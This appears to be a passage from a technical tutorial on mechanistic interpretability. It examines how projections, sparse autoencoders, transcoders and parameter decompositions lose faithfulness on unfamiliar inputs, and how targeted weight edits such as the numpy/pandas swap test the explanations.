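One-hot attention failed in the opposite direction. It matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original's accuracy of about 75%. At great depths, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the most weight but gave too much to other positions, and one-hot attention removes that error. This simplification uses no data, so fitting it to deeper sentences could not have made it match the original more closely.

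The results on new structures are weaker evidence about distribution shift than they appear, because a random sentence of normal length almost always has a new structure. Sixteen pairs of brackets, for example, can be arranged in about 35 million ways. Friedman and colleagues checked this with a fresh sample from the training distribution and got nearly the same results as on the longer sentences with new structures. Their set of familiar structures, which they treat as in-distribution, contains no sentence longer than 30 tokens and is much easier than typical training text. An ordinary held-out sample would therefore have revealed the flaws in the four-dimensional projection. The deeper sentences are a clearer case of systematic shift. At depths 11 and 12, a projection to eight dimensions did poorly, while the original still succeeded.

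### Code, and cases with little or no gap

Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection test on models that predict the next character of computer code. The models had four layers with four heads each and were trained on about 202,000 Java functions nested at most three deep. The test sets were new Java functions, more deeply nested Java functions, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The researchers simplified one head at a time and counted only characters that the original model had predicted correctly.

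Agreement was consistently lower in the unfamiliar languages than in Java. The difference was statistically significant at every number of dimensions tested, although the significance test compared averages from only three trained models. On characters that the original got wrong, agreement was lower overall, but the gap between Java and the other languages was generally smaller.

The gap was small for spaces and for Java keywords, which the model can often predict from nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head to 16 dimensions lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages. That head seems to copy earlier text by finding a previous occurrence of the current word and attending to what followed it. An average over all characters and heads would have hidden most of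 this failure.

More deeply nested Java produced no visible gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in real code, unlike in the artificial language, other parts of the text also indicate which bracket comes next. The bracket program might therefore pass a depth test on real Java functions because the rest of the model makes up for its errors. Testing the program itself would require code in which those other clues are absent or misleading.

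Simplified models also had little trouble with SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "turn thrice". They showed no gap on new combinations with the verb "jump" and a small one on longer outputs. The original model probably represents "jump" much like the other verbs, so a simplification fitted to those verbs would also work for "jump".

### How a close fit can discard what a new domain needs

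A projection keeps the directions in which the fitting data has the largest values. Dropping a direction in which those values are small adds almost no error on the fitting data, but the model may rely on that direction in other domains.

Suppose a head represents nesting depth with two numbers and uses the same vector for queries and keys. Depth 1 is $(3, 0.1)$, depth 2 is $(-3, 0.1)$ and depth 3 is $(3, 2)$. The fitting data contains only depths 1 and 2, in equal numbers. The average squared value is 9 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second, so projecting onto the first direction keeps 99.9% of the total.

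This projection works on the fitting data. For a query at depth 1, the scores for keys at depths 1 and 2 are 9.01 and −8.99 in the original, and 9 and −9 after projection. Both versions put nearly all the weight on the correct key.

Now take a query at depth 3. The original scores are

$$\text{depth 3: } 3\cdot 3+2\cdot 2=13,\qquad \text{depth 1: } 3\cdot 3+2\cdot 0.1=9.2,\qquad \text{depth 2: } -8.8 .$$

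The softmax gives 98% of the weight to depth 3 before projection. After projection, depths 3 and 1 both score 9, so each gets half. The simplified head still distinguishes odd depths from even ones, but projection removed the number that separates depth 3 from depth 1.

Adding depth 3 to the fitting data only partly solves the problem. With equal shares of all three depths, the best single direction is about $(0.97, 0.24)$, and the right key gets 82% of the weight. The fit can drop a feature that is present in the data and matters for the answer if that feature accounts for too little of the variance.

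The errors in the bracket language fit this explanation. On new structures, the simplified models usually attended to a position an even number of places away from the right one, which suggests they kept information about whether a depth is odd or even but lost some finer detail. When Friedman and colleagues plotted vectors from deeper sentences, the unfamiliar depths overlapped more than the familiar ones in the directions the projection kept. They think the original model may separate those depths in directions the projection dropped, but they did not test this directly. One could restore the dropped directions one at a time and check whether the errors disappear.

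### Sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar text and images

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders don't drop directions in the same way, because they learn thousands of features. But they learn features that help reconstruct their training data, so they may learn none for topics that are rare or missing in that data.

A substitute can be much less accurate on domains it was not fitted to. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on educational web text, using vectors from layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B. They also tested a public autoencoder from the Llama Scope project, made for layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of variance each autoencoder explained, which is 1 minus the FVU.

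| Text | Qwen autoencoder | Llama Scope autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.672 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.668 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.551 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.657 |

Text from United Nations debates had little effect on either autoencoder, and Russian text had a large effect on only one. So whether a domain counts as unfamiliar depends on the substitute as well as the text.

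Koriagin and colleagues also report the language model's loss with the autoencoder in place. For Qwen, it was 2.385 on general text and 0.935 on chemistry, although the autoencoder reconstructed chemistry much less accurately. The chemistry texts are presumably easier to predict. Without the unmodified model's loss on the same texts, we can't tell how much the autoencoder raised the loss in either domain.

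For Russian, we can estimate a lower limit on how much the autoencoder raised the model's loss. Koriagin and colleagues trained a small second autoencoder on the errors of the first and added the two outputs together, which reduced the loss from 4.716 to 2.060. If the model with both autoencoders is no better than the unmodified model, the first autoencoder alone raised the loss by at least 2.66 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by about 14.

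The repair left the results on general text almost unchanged. Retraining the whole autoencoder on the debates raised explained variance on the debates from 0.693 to 0.850, but lowered it on general text from 0.719 to 0.515. Someone who tested only on the debates would have preferred the retrained version and missed the drop on general text.

Image models show a similar range. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained autoencoders on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on textures and faces. For the SigLIP model, explained variance was 0.61 on ImageNet, 0.54 on textures and 0.52 on faces. The average squared error was slightly lower on textures than on ImageNet (0.38 compared with 0.39) because the texture vectors varied less, so squared error alone would have shown no loss on textures.

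The gap can be much bigger when an autoencoder is used to change behaviour. *SAeUron* (2025) uses one to stop an image generator from producing a chosen artistic style. When the autoencoder's training data covered only half of the styles, removal succeeded 99.8% of the time for those styles and 51.0% for the others. The score for preserving the remaining styles also fell, from 99.2% to 67.4%. The paper presents the 51.0% as evidence that autoencoders generalise, and some of the ability does carry over, but the 99.8% overstates how well removal works on new styles.

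Such losses have no agreed explanation. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) suggests that ordinary training rewards shortcuts that work only on the training data. The paper adds random masking during training and reports better results on unfamiliar data but less accurate reconstruction.

### A geometric account and a quick repair

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, propose that the loss occurs because a new domain uses different directions. For each domain, they find the $r$ directions in which a layer's vectors have the largest average squared values. They do something similar for the *dictionary*, the list of output directions that an autoencoder or transcoder has learned. If $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ are the projections onto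 these two sets of directions, the *faithfulness gap* is

$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}}-\Pi_{\text{dict}}\|_F .$$

Let $\mathcal L(\Pi)$ be the average squared length that vectors from the new domain lose under a projection $\Pi$. Lim and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\lambda_r-\lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; \mathcal L(\Pi_{\text{dict}})-\mathcal L(\Pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2 ,$$

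where $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the average squared values along the new domain's main directions, from largest to smallest. In the two-number example, suppose the new domain contains only depth 3. Then $\lambda_1=13$, $\lambda_2=0$ and $\Delta^2=8/13$, so both limits equal 4. That is exactly the squared length lost when $(3,2)$ becomes $(3,0)$.

The theorem covers projections onto $r$ directions, but a real transcoder isn't restricted to its $r$ strongest directions. The one for GPT-2 Small has 24,576 features for vectors of 768 numbers, while $r$ is 64. So only measurement can show whether a wider gap makes the transcoder less faithful.

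Lim and colleagues trained transcoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small and one of Pythia-1.4B, then tested them on web text newer than each model's training data, on company financial filings, and on HaluEval, a set of prompts meant to provoke false answers. The table gives the overlap between the two sets of 64 directions, calculated from the published values of $\Delta$. It also gives *comprehensiveness*, their measure of how far the correct token's score falls when the 32 most important features are removed, relative to the effect of removing all features.

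| | Held-out training text | Later web text | Financial filings | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: overlap | 73% | 70% | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-2: comprehensiveness | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| GPT-2: after repair | 1.109 | 1.494 | 1.618 | 0.963 |
| Pythia: overlap | 53% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Pythia: comprehensiveness | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |
| Pythia: after repair | 0.820 | 1.354 | 1.652 | 1.693 |

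The overlap drops sharply on filings and HaluEval, as expected from the theory, but comprehensiveness does not fall with it. Before the repair, comprehensiveness was lower than on held-out training text in only one of the six new settings, GPT-2 on HaluEval. For Pythia's transcoder, the overlap fell from 53% on held-out training text to 10% on filings, but comprehensiveness was higher on the filings.

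Comprehensiveness is also a poor measure of agreement with the original layer, because it only compares the transcoder's output with and without certain features. A value above 1 means that removing 32 features does more harm than removing all of them, so it isn't clear that 1.6 is better than 1.0.

Lim and colleagues compared the model's loss with and without the transcoder. Before the repair, the difference was small, between 0.020 and 0.047 nats across the six settings, but they replaced only one layer. Loss is also a capability metric, so a small difference doesn't rule out larger changes in individual predictions.

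The *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer* repairs the transcoder by keeping its features but changing what each one adds to the output. It first rotates the dictionary towards the new domain's main directions, then adjusts it to fit about 2,000 vectors from that domain. The repair took less than three seconds for either model and reduced the loss difference in all six settings. On HaluEval with GPT-2, the difference fell from 0.047 to 0.0014.

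The results for each step alone support the theory less well than the combined result does. Closing the gap is not enough to improve comprehensiveness, since rotation alone closes it completely but lowered GPT-2's score on HaluEval from 0.74 to 0.44. The adjustment without the rotation raised the score to 0.85, even though most of the gap remained, and the two together raised it to 0.96.

The repair also has practical limits. Lim and colleagues chose its settings separately for each domain. The loss difference on HaluEval was 0.0014 with 2,048 vectors and 0.0121 with 4,096, though it fell again with larger samples. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference only fell from 0.065 to 0.060. The repair leaves the features unchanged, so it can't add one for a concept that the transcoder never learned to detect. Once a researcher has fitted the transcoder to financial filings, testing its generalisation requires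 a different domain.

### Searching for the worst disagreement

An average over any of these domains can hide rare failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) made an early attempt to look for such failures directly. They tested three published circuits, each proposed as an explanation of how a small transformer does one task. The first finds the recipient in sentences like "Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to". The second completes a year so that it falls after one already given. The third predicts the next parameter name in the description of a Python function.

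They used *resample ablation*. For each test input, they also ran the model on a second input of the same type and used the values from that run for every connection outside the circuit. If the circuit contains everything that matters for the task, the output should barely change. They combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacements and ranked the million pairs by the KL divergence of the resulting output from the full model's output. They also repeated the test with more closely matched pairs, such as sentences that mentioned the same place and object, as in the original studies.

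| Circuit | Average, matched pairs | Average, any pair | Worst, any pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 0.59 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| Parameter name | 1.38 | 3.91 | 12.07 |

Even with matched pairs, the worst case for the recipient circuit was roughly 8.8 nats, more than 15 standard deviations above the average. With unrestricted pairs, the circuit's average rose almost ninefold. The published explanation of this circuit does not involve the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter much. However, unrestricted pairs also give later layers a mixture of two quite different sentences, which may itself cause some disruption.

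The worst cases suggest what a circuit might be missing. For parameter names, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement, a function with a parameter called `file`. The circuit often predicted `file` even though the test input didn't contain it. The year circuit did best, with its top prediction matching the full model's in all ten of its worst cases.

For the recipient circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many bad cases involved a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But the ten worst pairs contain only six different test sentences, and three of those mention a basketball. The right answer is a woman's name in all ten pairs, and the names in the replacement sentences are usually men's. Components that carry information about gender would explain these ten cases at least as well. Testing all combinations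 of names and objects could separate the two explanations.

They found these cases by ranking random pairs, so searching directly for larger disagreements could find worse ones. For the bracket program, a tester could start with an ordinary Java function, make small changes such as renaming a variable or adding a pair of brackets, and keep each change that raises the KL divergence. The changed function should stay within the claimed domain, because a failure outside it would not test the original claim. Prompts like those in HaluEval cannot replace this search, because they are designed to make the language model give false answers, which it may do with or without the substitute.

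More recent work varies the prompts systematically. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted circuits for the recipient task from one version of the prompts and tested them on others. Faithfulness scores normally run from 0, for a circuit that recovers none of the model's performance, to 1, for one that recovers all of it. With one common extraction method, a circuit found on two-person sentences scored 0.07 on such sentences, −0.41 on sentences with filler text and −0.62 on sentences that mentioned three people. The circuit therefore failed even on the kind of prompt it was extracted from. A tester should always report the score on familiar inputs next to the score on new ones, so that readers don't attribute a failure to the change in inputs when the substitute never worked.

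### When a limited domain is enough

If the bracket program reproduces the head on Java functions nested at most three deep, it can help to explain how the model handles those functions, even if it fails at depth twelve. This is a fair defence of the program as long as the claim stated that limit before the test.

Anyone who uses the program then has to check that their inputs are within the limit. This is easy for nesting depth, because a few lines of code can count brackets. It is much harder when the domain is "text like the training data", as for most autoencoders and transcoders. Out-of-distribution detectors estimate whether an input comes from the same distribution as the training data, but the user needs to know whether the substitute works on that input. Pythia's transcoder had no worse a comprehensiveness score on financial filings, even though a detector should flag them as unfamiliar.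 The four-dimensional projection of the bracket model failed on fresh sentences from the training distribution, which a detector should accept.

It is safer to run the original model alongside the changed one on a sample of the inputs people actually use and measure how often they agree. The user should measure agreement separately for each kind of prediction that matters, since good agreement on spaces and keywords can hide poor agreement on repeated names. The user should repeat the check whenever someone retrains the model or refits the substitute.

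These checks are possible only for inputs the user already has. Many people want a readable substitute so they can predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tried, including dangerous ones. For that, they need both agreement on a limited domain and a reason to expect the match to continue outside it, such as evidence that the substitute computes its answer the same way as the original.

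## Editing a component to test the explanation of it

One way to test an explanation of a component is to change the component and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. If the bracket head carries forward the type of the bracket it attends to, forcing it to attend to the round bracket in `print(items[0` instead of the square one should make the model write `)` instead of `]`. Predictions that don't depend on open brackets should stay the same. If the head only signals that some bracket is open, forcing it to attend to a different one should make little difference.

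Correctly predicting the effect of an edit is stronger evidence for an explanation than matching outputs. A substitute trained to match a component's outputs will usually match them well even if the explanation attached to it is wrong. But a wrong explanation would predict an edit's effect only by luck, as long as the training didn't reward that effect. This advantage disappears when researchers train the model to produce the effect. For example, fine-tuning a model until it writes `)` on demand gives no evidence about how the original model chose its brackets.

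A successful edit doesn't fully confirm the explanation, because it may work through a route that the unedited model never uses. An edit may also have no effect simply because a backup component took over. Either result applies only to the inputs tested.

### Splitting weights into parts that read and write

*Parameter decomposition* splits a network's weight matrices into parts small enough to edit one at a time. Each part, called a *subcomponent*, is a rank-1 matrix $UV^\top$, built from two vectors. Its effect on an input vector $x$ is

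$$UV^\top x = (V\cdot x)\,U .$$

The subcomponent measures how far $x$ points along $V$ and outputs $U$ multiplied by that amount. With $V=(1,0)$, $U=(0,2)$ and $x=(3,7)$, the amount is 3 and the output is $3U=(0,6)$. A researcher can therefore edit $U$ to change the subcomponent's output without changing which inputs it responds to.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), works as follows:

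1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents plus a remainder, and train the subcomponents so that the remainder stays small.
2. Train a second network to estimate the *causal importance* $g$ of every subcomponent at every position in a text. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent there shouldn't affect the output, and a value of 1 means that the model needs it.
3. Penalise importance, so that the model needs as few subcomponents as possible on any one input. A further penalty discourages subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because these may combine several unrelated jobs.
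4. Multiply each subcomponent by a number $m$, its *mask*, which may lie anywhere between $g$ and 1. Run the model with the masked weights and penalise the KL divergence from the original output.

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays in place. One with an importance of 0 may be removed fully, partly or not at all, and the output should stay the same in every case.

The finished decomposition uses 9,972 subcomponents, of which about 205 are active at each position. When Braun and colleagues ran the model with only the active ones, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a 26% increase in perplexity. The original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training. The active subcomponents therefore account for much of what the model does, but they leave out a good deal of what it learned later.

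### Why VPD looks for the worst removals

Removing all the inactive subcomponents at once is too easy a test. Braun and colleagues describe a fake decomposition that would pass it. The decomposition has a separate subcomponent for each training text, which produces the right output for that text, and all the others are declared inactive. Removing the others leaves a perfect output, even though the subcomponents are just a list of memorised answers. The fake fails if some of the others stay on, because their outputs are added to the right one and spoil it.

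Trying random combinations helps, but it can miss serious failures. Suppose 100 inactive subcomponents all write along a direction that affects the answer, half contributing $+0.1$ and half $-0.1$, so that together they cancel out. If each is multiplied by a random mask between 0 and 1, the total is typically about 0.3 away from zero. Keeping all the positive ones and removing all the negative ones gives a total of 5, about 17 times as much. Random sampling would practically never find that combination, so VPD also uses gradient ascent to search for the masks that change the output most.

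Braun and colleagues demonstrated the difference with the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for a small set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction. When the search removed everything outside the set, six subcomponents were enough, and they raised the probability to 0.895. Partially removing the others at random raised it further, to 0.969, but the most damaging removals they found lowered it to below 0.0005. A search that used random removals kept 14 subcomponents, and the worst-case probability was again below 0.0005.

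When the search included worst-case removals, it kept 150 subcomponents, and the worst-case probability was 0.443. This comparison favours the larger set, because only the search that produced it included this kind of attack. For a matching sentence about a prince, the final test used an attack of four optimisation steps, the same number as the search. A longer attack might do more damage.

Another example gives more direct evidence because it includes a test on the original model. After `< u , v`, the model gives `>` a probability of 0.547. Removing the first of three attention contributions to this answer, the one from layer 1, lowered the probability to 0.015. Braun and colleagues then kept only the 158 subcomponents they had found for this prediction and removed the same layer-1 outputs from that set. The probability of `>` stayed at about 1. This second test alone would wrongly suggest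 that the model doesn't need layer 1's attention here. The full model also contains computations that favour other answers, which the reduced model lacks.

VPD doesn't fully pass its own test either. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for bad masks and 40.2 after 320 steps, so removing some supposedly unimportant parts destroys the model's behaviour. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because an adversary can combine many tiny disturbances that would never occur together in practice. They suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that people will actually make. That is reasonable for editing, as long as researchers state which removals their claim covers.

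### A first edit by hand

Braun and colleagues also used the decomposition to edit the model, aiming to make every emoticon a surprised face. They chose a subcomponent in layer 2 that is active on the first character of emoticons such as `:)` and mostly inactive on the same characters elsewhere. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that strongly favours the token `o`. As predicted, the model became more likely to continue emoticons with `o`.

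For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters (small added matrices) to do the same while penalising changes to nearby tokens. An adapter trained on 10 examples changed the nearby tokens less than the manual edit but changed the rest of the text more. With 947 examples, the adapter did better on both measures, so the manual edit is not the best way to change this behaviour. It is better evidence about how the model works, though, because it follows from an explanation, while the adapter only shows that some weight change can produce the desired result.

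The evidence has two weaknesses. Braun and colleagues say they deliberately picked a behaviour with a few dedicated subcomponents, and they used the decomposition to choose the test inputs. Their wider measure of side effects leaves out every token on which the edited subcomponent is causally important. If that subcomponent were also important in some text without emoticons, the measure would miss any damage there. Choosing the non-target set by reading the text would avoid this problem.

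### Decomposing only the parts that chosen inputs use

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, look only for the subcomponents that matter on a chosen set of inputs. Everything else goes into a *catch-all component*, the difference between the original matrix $W$ and the sum of the subcomponents. During training, the method replaces $W$ with

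$$W' = \sum_i m_i\,U_iV_i^\top + m_\Delta\Bigl(W-\sum_i U_iV_i^\top\Bigr).$$

When every mask is 1, this is exactly $W$. Training uses two streams of text, the target inputs and ordinary text. On the target inputs, the search for the worst masks may remove any share of the catch-all component, so the subcomponents have to produce the right output without it. On ordinary text, the catch-all component stays fully in place. The importance penalty applies to the subcomponents in both streams but never to the catch-all component, so anything needed only for ordinary text ends up there.

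The ordinary text is necessary because a narrow set of inputs leaves most of each subcomponent undetermined. Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix in two dimensions and every target input is a multiple of $(1,0)$. A subcomponent with $U=(1,0)$ and $V=(1,c)$ reproduces $W$ on these inputs for any value of $c$, so $c$ can't be determined from them. But removing the subcomponent changes the output for the input $(0,1)$ from $(0,1)$ to $(-c,1)$, which is no change if $c$ is 0 and a large one if $c$ is 5.

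Vigouroux and Sharkey first tried the method on a toy network in which parameter decomposition finds 100 mechanisms, one for each input feature. When they targeted three features, the method recovered exactly the three corresponding mechanisms, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

### Agreement between runs

A language model has no known list of mechanisms to check against, so Vigouroux and Sharkey tested whether the method gives consistent answers. They used the model that Braun and colleagues had decomposed. Their targets were two lines of Python, `import numpy as` and `import pandas as`, which the model completes with `np` and `pd`.

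They ran the decomposition twice from different random starting values and paired the most similar subcomponents. The read directions agreed closely. The write directions in the query and key matrices agreed somewhat less, probably because queries and keys can rotate together without changing the attention pattern. Two decompositions of the whole model had agreed much less, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for write directions and 0.51 for read directions, where 1 means identical. But the targeted task is far smaller, so the comparison doesn't show that the method would be equally stable on a large target.

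They also decomposed the model separately for each line. Of the 77 subcomponents found for both lines together, 69 had a strong match in the separate runs. Of these, 18 matched only in the numpy run, 19 only in the pandas run and 32 in both.

Yet the same two lines activate 1,708 subcomponents in the decomposition of the whole model. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that the method can merge two subcomponents into one when they are always active together on the target inputs. Agreement between runs therefore shows that the method gives repeatable results for a given target set, but the method could divide the same weights differently for a different target set.

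### A model that only handles CSS

Vigouroux and Sharkey then targeted CSS, the language that sets the layout and colours of web pages. Using about 7% of the computation needed for the whole model, they found 1,638 subcomponents. They ran the model with only these and compared it with the original on several programming languages and English.

The KL divergence was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language, where the reduced model often repeated a single word, such as "the" in English or "count" in Python. This contrast supports the claim that these subcomponents handle CSS in particular. But 0.6 is still a considerable change. At a similar divergence in the MEMIT experiments, the top token differed on more than half of the questions, although the relation may differ for code.

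The result is also less surprising than it looks, because one term in the training objective rewarded the model for working with the catch-all component removed. It shows that the training succeeded on new CSS files, but it doesn't test an independent prediction, as an edit can.

Destroying the model's CSS ability by removing the subcomponents was harder, because many of them are also used for other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore shortlisted those that are often active on CSS but rarely elsewhere. One helps predict units such as "px" after a number, and another is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. In three published examples, removing a single subcomponent made predictions worse on CSS and left predictions on other languages unchanged. This matches the explanations, but the examples come from a shortlist chosen for being specific to CSS.

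### Erasing and swapping two completions

The most demanding edits used a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its token tables. For the numpy and pandas lines, the method found 248 subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey removed each one separately and measured the KL divergence on both lines. They also measured it on more than 100,000 tokens of ordinary text from the Pile, excluding passages that contained either line. For this text, they recorded the value that only 1% of tokens exceeded.

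Some subcomponents mattered only for numpy, some only for pandas and some for both. Some of the shared ones, including those active at the start of every line, also mattered for ordinary text. Removing the subcomponents specific to one library completely suppressed its completion, `np` or `pd`, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also ran the decomposition on the two target lines alone, without ordinary text or a catch-all component. It reproduced the model's output on both lines, but removing any of its subcomponents badly damaged the model's output on ordinary text. Both decompositions would have passed a test that only compared outputs on the target lines. The edits showed that only the first had separated these completions from the rest of the model.

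Erasure is still fairly close to what the training rewarded. During training, the method repeatedly weakened low-importance subcomponents on ordinary text and penalised any change in the output. The small side effects show that this robustness extended to full removal and to new text.

The swap was a new kind of edit. Take a subcomponent specific to numpy, with read direction $V_n$ and write direction $U_n$, and a similar one for pandas, with $V_p$ and $U_p$. Let $a_n$ be the amount the first reads on the numpy line and $a_p$ the amount the second reads on the pandas line. The edit keeps both read directions and exchanges what they write:

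$$U_nV_n^\top \;\to\; \frac{a_p}{a_n}\,U_pV_n^\top,\qquad U_pV_p^\top \;\to\; \frac{a_n}{a_p}\,U_nV_p^\top .$$

On the numpy line, the first subcomponent now writes $a_pU_p$, which the second subcomponent used to write on the pandas line. If the explanation is right, the model should import numpy as `pd` and pandas as `np`. It did, including when the lines appeared within natural code. On most tokens of ordinary text, the KL divergence stayed below 0.1. Where the model had predicted `np` or `pd` for unrelated reasons, the completions stayed essentially the same, so the edit didn't swap the two tokens everywhere.

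The exchanged completions are stronger evidence than the small side effects. Removing the first subcomponent changes the matrix's output by $-(V_n\cdot x)\,U_n$. Swapping changes it by

$$(V_n\cdot x)\Bigl(\frac{a_p}{a_n}U_p-U_n\Bigr).$$

Erasing the subcomponent and swapping its write direction both change the output in proportion to $V_n\cdot x$. If $V_n\cdot x$ is close to zero on ordinary text, both edits will be harmless there, so a successful erasure makes it likely that the swap will also be harmless on ordinary text. But it doesn't imply that writing the other direction will produce the other completion, which depends on whether later layers use the two write directions as claimed.

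Vigouroux and Sharkey tried the swap on only two pairs of subcomponents, which they picked because they looked promising. One pair is in the attention of layer 9 and the other is in the same layer's MLP. They report that they tried no other pairs, so they didn't select two successes from many attempts, but two successes are weak evidence of how often such a swap would work.

The target behaviour is also unusually simple. Each completion is a short, memorised string that follows fixed wording, while a fact about a person can appear in many wordings and contexts. The model is about the size of GPT-2-small, and a larger one may store the same association in more places. Random text also contains few lines similar to the edited ones. Testing the edited model on lines such as `import tensorflow as` would show whether the edit affects other abbreviations.

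### Separating an edit from reconstruction damage

Researchers also edit the features of sparse autoencoders, but inserting an autoencoder changes the model before they edit anything. The autoencoder describes a vector $h$ inside the model as

$$h = b + Dz + e,$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset, $D$ holds the feature directions, $z$ says how active each feature is, and $e$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. If a researcher changes $z$ to $z'$ and inserts $b+Dz'$, the model loses $e$ as well.

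A *null edit* measures this loss. The researcher inserts the reconstruction with $z$ unchanged and compares the output with the original. Suppose the model gives "good" a probability of 80% as the next word in a film review. The null edit lowers it to 65%, and setting a feature for positive sentiment to zero in the reconstruction lowers it to 60%. Of the 20-point drop from the original model, 15 points come from the reconstruction and 5 from removing the feature.

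Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe a way to avoid the loss. The researcher adds only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the original vector:

$$h' = h + D(z'-z).$$

This keeps $e$, so a null edit now returns exactly $h$. But the edited vector may still not resemble anything the model normally produces. Raising a feature far above its usual level, or activating two features that never occur together, can still disrupt later layers. Using values of $z'$ that occur on real text can reduce this risk.

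An edit can also change the output just because it moves the vector a long way. To check this, the researcher adds random vectors of the same length as $D(z'-z)$. If they lower the probability of "good" as much as the sentiment edit does, the edit provides no evidence about what the feature means.

The lengths of the edits have to match when measured in the model's own vector, not in the feature's activation. Doubling the length of a feature's direction and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so an edit of strength 5 can change the model's vector twice as much with one autoencoder as with another.

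Another useful comparison is with a simple direction calculated without an autoencoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark that measures how well an edit makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. An edit using the difference between the model's average vectors for different languages scored 84.5, while the same approach with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two edits acted on different layers, so the gap may not be due to the autoencoder alone. Still, the result shows that a behaviour can be controlled effectively without autoencoder features, so successful steering with such a feature is weak evidence that the model itself relies on that feature.

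### How the effect depends on the strength of the edit

Testing an edit at only one strength can mislead, because a model's output usually changes in proportion to the edit only when the edit is small. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and the first one's score is higher by $s$. The model then picks the first token with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. At $s=0$, this probability is 0.5 and its slope is 0.25. If the slope stayed constant, an edit that raised $s$ from 0 to 0.4 would increase the probability to 0.6, which is close to the actual value of 0.599. An edit that raised $s$ from 0 to 4 would increase it to 1.5, which is impossible, and the actual value is 0.982.

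The slope can just as easily underestimate the effect of a large edit. If $s$ starts at 6, the probability is 0.998 and small edits hardly change it. Extrapolating from the slope at that point, lowering $s$ by 6 would reduce the probability by about 0.015, but the actual drop is about 0.5. Braun and colleagues warn of this problem in attention, where slopes can make a component seem much less important than removing it would show.

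A researcher should test a range of edit strengths, both positive and negative, and plot the target effect and the side effects together. A steady change that starts with small edits supports the claim that the model normally responds to the edited direction. If the behaviour appears only when the edit is much larger than the natural variation in the model's vectors, and the model's ordinary text is already incoherent by then, the edit has disturbed the model without showing how it normally works.

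### A successful edit that uses the wrong route

Even a small, precise edit can produce the predicted output without using the model's own mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a three-number version of an argument that Makelov and colleagues made in 2024. Input A produces the vector $(2,0,1)$ inside the model, and input B produces $(0,0,0)$. The output is the sum of the second and third numbers, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B. The first number differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, the second could affect the output but is normally zero, and the third causes the difference in output.

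Suppose a researcher believes that the direction $(1,1,0)$ carries the relevant information and copies A's value along it into B. B's vector becomes $(1,1,0)$ and the output changes from 0 to 1, as predicted. But the third number, which the model normally uses, is still 0. The edit changed the output by writing a signal from the first number into the second, a route that the unedited model never uses.

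Copying each number separately reveals the mistake. Copying the first or second number from A to B leaves the output at 0, while copying the third changes it to 1. In a real model, the researcher would split the edited direction into the part that differs between inputs and the part that affects later layers. If neither part has an effect by itself, the combined edit's success doesn't support the explanation.

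### A model designed for swapping

In the examples so far, researchers looked for editable parts after training. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, built such a part into the model from the start. In many current transformers, the MLP layer computes two vectors from its input, multiplies them number by number, and passes the result through a final matrix. STEM takes one of the two vectors from a table instead, with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

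$$y = W_d\bigl(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g x)\odot T[t]\bigr).$$

Here $T[t]$ is the table row for the current token $t$, $\odot$ means multiplying element by element, and SiLU is a non-linear function. The other vector, $W_gx$, still depends on the context. Every layer with this design has its own table.

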